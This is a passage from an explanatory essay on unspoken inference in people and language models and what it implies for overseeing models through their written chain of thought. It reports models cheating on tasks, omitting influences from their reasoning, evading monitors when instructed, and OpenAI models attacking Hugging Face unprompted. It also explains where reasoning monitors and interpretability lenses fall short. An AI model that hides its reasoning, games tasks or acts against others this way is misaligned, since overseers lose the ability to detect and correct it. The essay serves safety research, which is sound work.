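Facts can also go unconnected when different people know them. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, reviewed research on fish oil and on Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Studies had found that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Other studies had found that Raynaud's patients tended to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients.

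This is a two-hop inference, with the properties of blood as the bridge. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other's papers, and Swanson found no article that had made the connection. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge", since anyone could have read both sets of papers. Unlike in the tumour problem, perhaps nobody had both facts in mind. The conclusion was also less certain than the one about where Russ's spouse was born. Fish oil could change the blood without relieving the symptoms, so someone had to test whether it relieved them.

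Once Swanson knew that such gaps existed, he could look for more by searching for terms that two separate literatures shared. In 1988, he used eleven indirect connections to argue that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine.

In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a test of fish oil in 32 people with Raynaud's symptoms. The oil improved cold tolerance in people with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, but not in people whose symptoms came from another disease.

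## What unspoken inference implies for overseeing models by their written reasoning

If a model must write out its reasoning to carry out a harmful plan, someone can read the plan. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring chains of thought on this idea. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so developers can block the action or examine it more closely.

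"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is that a Transformer can't complete a long enough series of dependent steps without writing some of them down, and the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably require a lot of planning. The second is that models tend to write out what they are doing even when they don't need to. Some models that cheated on a task had written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. This tendency gives weaker assurance, because a model could lose it without losing any of its abilities.

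Investigators have already relied on models' written reasoning. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

Even when a model can't complete a task without writing out reasoning, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text. The incriminating part may be easy enough for the model to do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks.

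### Two ways for an inference to be missing

A model may make an inference while it answers without writing it down. If it says that Russ's spouse was born in Showing without mentioning that the spouse is Hay, it made that connection during the forward pass that produced the answer. A test that prevents the model from writing out its reasoning can measure how often it makes such inferences.

A model may also have made the inference during training, like the models that learned City 50337 was Paris from thousands of distances. Suppose a company trains its purchasing assistant on old invoices, complaints and memos that together suggest a certain supplier is dishonest, though the accusation appears in none of them. Asked to choose between that supplier and another, the assistant writes that the other is more reliable. That may be its actual reason, but a reader can't tell where the belief came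 from or whether the evidence supports it.

People also have settled beliefs of this kind. Those who connect a lemon with a hammer while learning the second of two pairs may not need to work out the connection at the test.

Models' limited ability to chain facts silently offers little protection here, because answering requires no chaining. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that developers who remove every document stating a dangerous fact may still leave enough scattered evidence for a model to infer it. Their models made such inferences unreliably, though, and mostly when the hidden concept was one they had already learned.

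Developers can look for such beliefs by asking about them directly. But a model may use a belief without being able to state it, as GPT-3.5 did with functions it could compute but not define.

### What people can report about their own thinking

In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord, as if by accident, and set it swinging. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most did not mention the swinging cord when he asked how they had thought of it. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody, but they credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

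*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses this experiment and many others. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, people memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Across several questions like this, the word pairs raised the share of people who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from about 10% to 20%. People seldom mentioned the words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

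About half of those people would have given the same answer without the word pairs, so their explanations may have been right. The other half probably gave similar explanations, even though the word pairs had influenced their answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what influenced them and instead offer a reason that seems plausible. People who only read about an experiment tended to suggest the same reasons as those who had taken part.

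Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers had often asked the wrong question. Someone explaining a choice afterwards may need to guess at causes she never noticed, but someone thinking aloud while she works only has to say what she is already paying attention to. For example, someone multiplying 24 by 36 can say each partial result as she reaches it.

Ericsson and Simon expected these reports to be accurate but incomplete. A person may say "Hay" on the way to "Showing", but she can't describe how the name came to mind. With practice, she may also stop attending to whole steps, and she will then no longer report them.

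Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working on a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud slowed people down but hardly affected how well they did (a correlation of −0.03). When researchers also asked for explanations, people did better than those who worked in silence. So thinking aloud by itself doesn't seem to change the outcome of people's thinking, though these results can't show how much of their thinking they leave unsaid.

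If models are like the people whom Nisbett and Wilson studied, a model's written reasoning will omit influences that aren't steps towards the answer and give plausible reasons instead. If Ericsson and Simon's account also applies, the reasoning will contain the intermediate results that the model needs to write but skip whatever it can do in one pass, so it should become less informative as models improve. The same text might then show every step of a calculation and still not reveal why the model favoured one answer from the start.

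### Where the comparison with people fails

People who think aloud do about as well as people who work silently, because they can do the same thinking either way. But a model that can't write out its reasoning often fails questions it would otherwise answer. When a task requires written steps, the text is part of the model's computation, so it is better evidence of the model's reasoning than a person's commentary is of theirs.

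Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest editing the reasoning, which is not possible with a person's thoughts, and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may have already settled on the answer and written reasoning that did not affect it.

But training shapes a model's reasoning far more directly than a laboratory experiment shapes a participant's. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers over many attempts. This does not directly reward clear writing, so the model's text may drift away from ordinary English. If developers also reward reasoning that is short or looks harmless, the text may come to reflect their preferences more than how the model reached its answer. Even rewarding only pleasant final answers could somewhat affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce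 both.

### How informative the reasoning is now

Brauer and colleagues summarise three studies in which models, much like people, left out influences on their answers when explaining them. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples with a misleading pattern, such as the right answer always being option A. The pattern affected the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models also made up justifications on ordinary comparison questions, where nobody had planted a pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer reasoning models by putting hints in the prompt. In many settings, models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time, although the rate was much higher in some others.

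Tests that give the model a hint show little about tasks that require written steps, because the hint supplies an answer without reasoning. Partly for this reason, many safety researchers now measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the written reasoning what a model is doing and why. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, because it requires the text to reflect what produced the answer.

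*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" is legible but has poor coverage, because it omits that the spouse is Hay. But a made-up justification could score well on both measures if it is clear and leads to the same answer.

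The most important recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, then tried to answer a question about what Astra had done. The questions were about whether a hint had changed Astra's answer, which steps it had taken, or whether it had done something specific, such as cheating on a coding task. The score depended on both the share of real cases the monitor caught and the share of innocent cases it cleared. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72,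 and one that flags everything gets zero.

The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it could read only the chain of thought. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length. This is roughly what we would expect from Ericsson and Simon's account if a model needs to write less.

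In two other tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In one, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion, like the reasons people gave for choosing Tide. Yet Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought would have missed those acknowledgements.

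OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models when it is prevented from reasoning in writing. These include tasks that require an immediate number, so the model can't reason within its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take a person. This estimate is rough, but it makes it unsafe to assume that the limits of older models still hold.

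OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests described above. In a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags came from a similar monitor, they could have decreased partly because the monitor had less to read.

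Astra's design has also drawn criticism. Kahn reports that part of the model is looped, like some of the small models described earlier, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Some experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He still expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

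### Reading steps that a model does not write

A developer can also look for unwritten steps in the model's internal numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues searched several Claude models for internal representations that a model can put into words, whether or not it does.

Their method, called the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change to the internal numbers *h* in one layer affects the numbers in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

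*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*.

Multiplying a layer's internal numbers by *J* and running the result through the model's final step for choosing a token gives a ranked list of the words those numbers tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts helps separate a general readiness to say "spider" from the effects of one particular sentence.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the bridge entity produced the answer that matched the new entity 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

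The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether swapping the bridge worked only because the representation of "ant" already included some of the answer "6". Swapping the bridge took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the bridge before it had computed the answer.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest of these word representations at each position, over a range of layers. When the range was wide, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, but accuracy on simple classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Removing the representations hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps. The researchers think the written steps hold some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise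 have to hold internally.

They compare these representations to the global workspace in a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes reportable once many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The comparison is useful for oversight because it suggests that the unspoken steps in flexible reasoning may be readable by people. For example, in a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

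Another experiment shows that a monitor relying on the lens would still miss a lot. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| What the model had to do | After the replacement |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Said French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
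| Continue the passage | Still wrote in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changed language partway through | Still answered correctly |

The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four kinds of task, but the model depended on that representation only for the first two. So a word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show, as when it kept track of line length to break lines at a regular width and no number appeared in the lens. Influences of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson studied might well work in this automatic way, and then neither the written reasoning nor the lens would show them.

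The lens also finds only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It lists words without showing how they are related, so "trick" might appear because the model is planning a trick or because it has noticed someone else's. The lens may also miss inferences made during training. For example, it might show "Paris" but not the distances from which the model learned that City 50337 was Paris.

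Simpler methods can recover some unspoken steps too. When DeepSeek V3 gave wrong answers to Brauer and colleagues' addition problems, its activations often still contained both of the facts to be added, but not their sum. Someone inspecting the activations could therefore see that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. The Jacobian lens found these values at the same layers and positions as Brauer and colleagues' method, with similar accuracy. But they knew what kind of intermediate value each task required, while an auditor looking for an unexpected plan would know much less about what to look for.

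### How far the limits justify confidence

The experiments on two-hop questions give some reason for confidence in overseeing models by their written reasoning. Models failed to combine two newly learned facts about invented people, and recent open models rarely answered four-hop questions from memory without writing out their reasoning. A plan with many dependent steps should be harder still. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when told to, but apparently not on tasks that required written reasoning.

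However, many of these limits depend on training. Small models, for example, could use a fact as the second step of an inference once they had practised doing so. Large models have also become much better at answering without written reasoning, and filler tokens help some of them further. Permanent safety measures should not rely on these limits where more training could remove them.

The most reassuring failures also involve facts that models had to retrieve from their weights. An agent carrying out a long task with tools usually has emails, files and instructions in its prompt. When the facts were in the prompt, the same open models that did poorly from memory made inferences of two or three hops almost perfectly without writing out their reasoning. An agent may therefore make a short harmful inference silently more easily than the experiments with Russ and Hay suggest.

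Better silent reasoning would probably make written reasoning sparser before making it unnecessary. Suppose a plan takes 12 steps, each depending on the one before. A model that can do only one step before writing down a result has to write at least 11 intermediate results. A model that can do three steps at a time has to write at least three, and one that can do six has to write at least one. The model could write more out of habit, but if it didn't, a monitor would have to work out the missing steps between the written ones.

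A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on reading the model's reasoning, developers have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought.

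Two-hop questions alone can't show how reliably written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Balesni and colleagues warn that models' failures to combine fictional facts without writing out their reasoning could make written reasoning look like a more reliable safeguard than it is. They recommend having models carry out whole tasks while a monitor reads their reasoning, and measuring how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Such tests measure oversight more directly, but they can include only the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers think of.

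Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model, and they recommend monitoring only alongside other safety methods. OpenAI published such results for Astra and released it despite the decline in monitorability because it judged the model to be better behaved. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations. To be useful, such a limit should be set before the next model is tested, perhaps as the longest dangerous task a model may complete without writing anything down.
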